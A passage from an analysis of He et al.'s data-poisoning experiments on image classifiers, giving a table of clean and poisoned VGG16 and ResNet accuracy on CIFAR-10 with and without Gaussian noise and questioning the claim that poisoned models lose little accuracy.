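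On other datasets, the poisoned models were less accurate from the start, by 5 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 7 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. He et al. nevertheless describe the clean and poisoned models' accuracies as almost the same. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when they added random (Gaussian) noise to the test images.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Share lost to noise |
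|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clean | 89% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG16 | Poisoned | 75% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned | 76% | 41% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 78% | 63% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Poisoned | 73% | 37% | 49% |

The last column compares each model with its own accuracy on undisturbed images, which separates the poisoned models' fragility from the accuracy they had already lost. R can also measure the effect of the poisoning itself. For VGG16, it is 16% on ordinary images (89% to 75%) and 44% on noisy ones (80% to 45%). He et al. report accuracy under random noise only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much such noise would lower accuracy on TinyImageNet, where the poisoning was best hidden.
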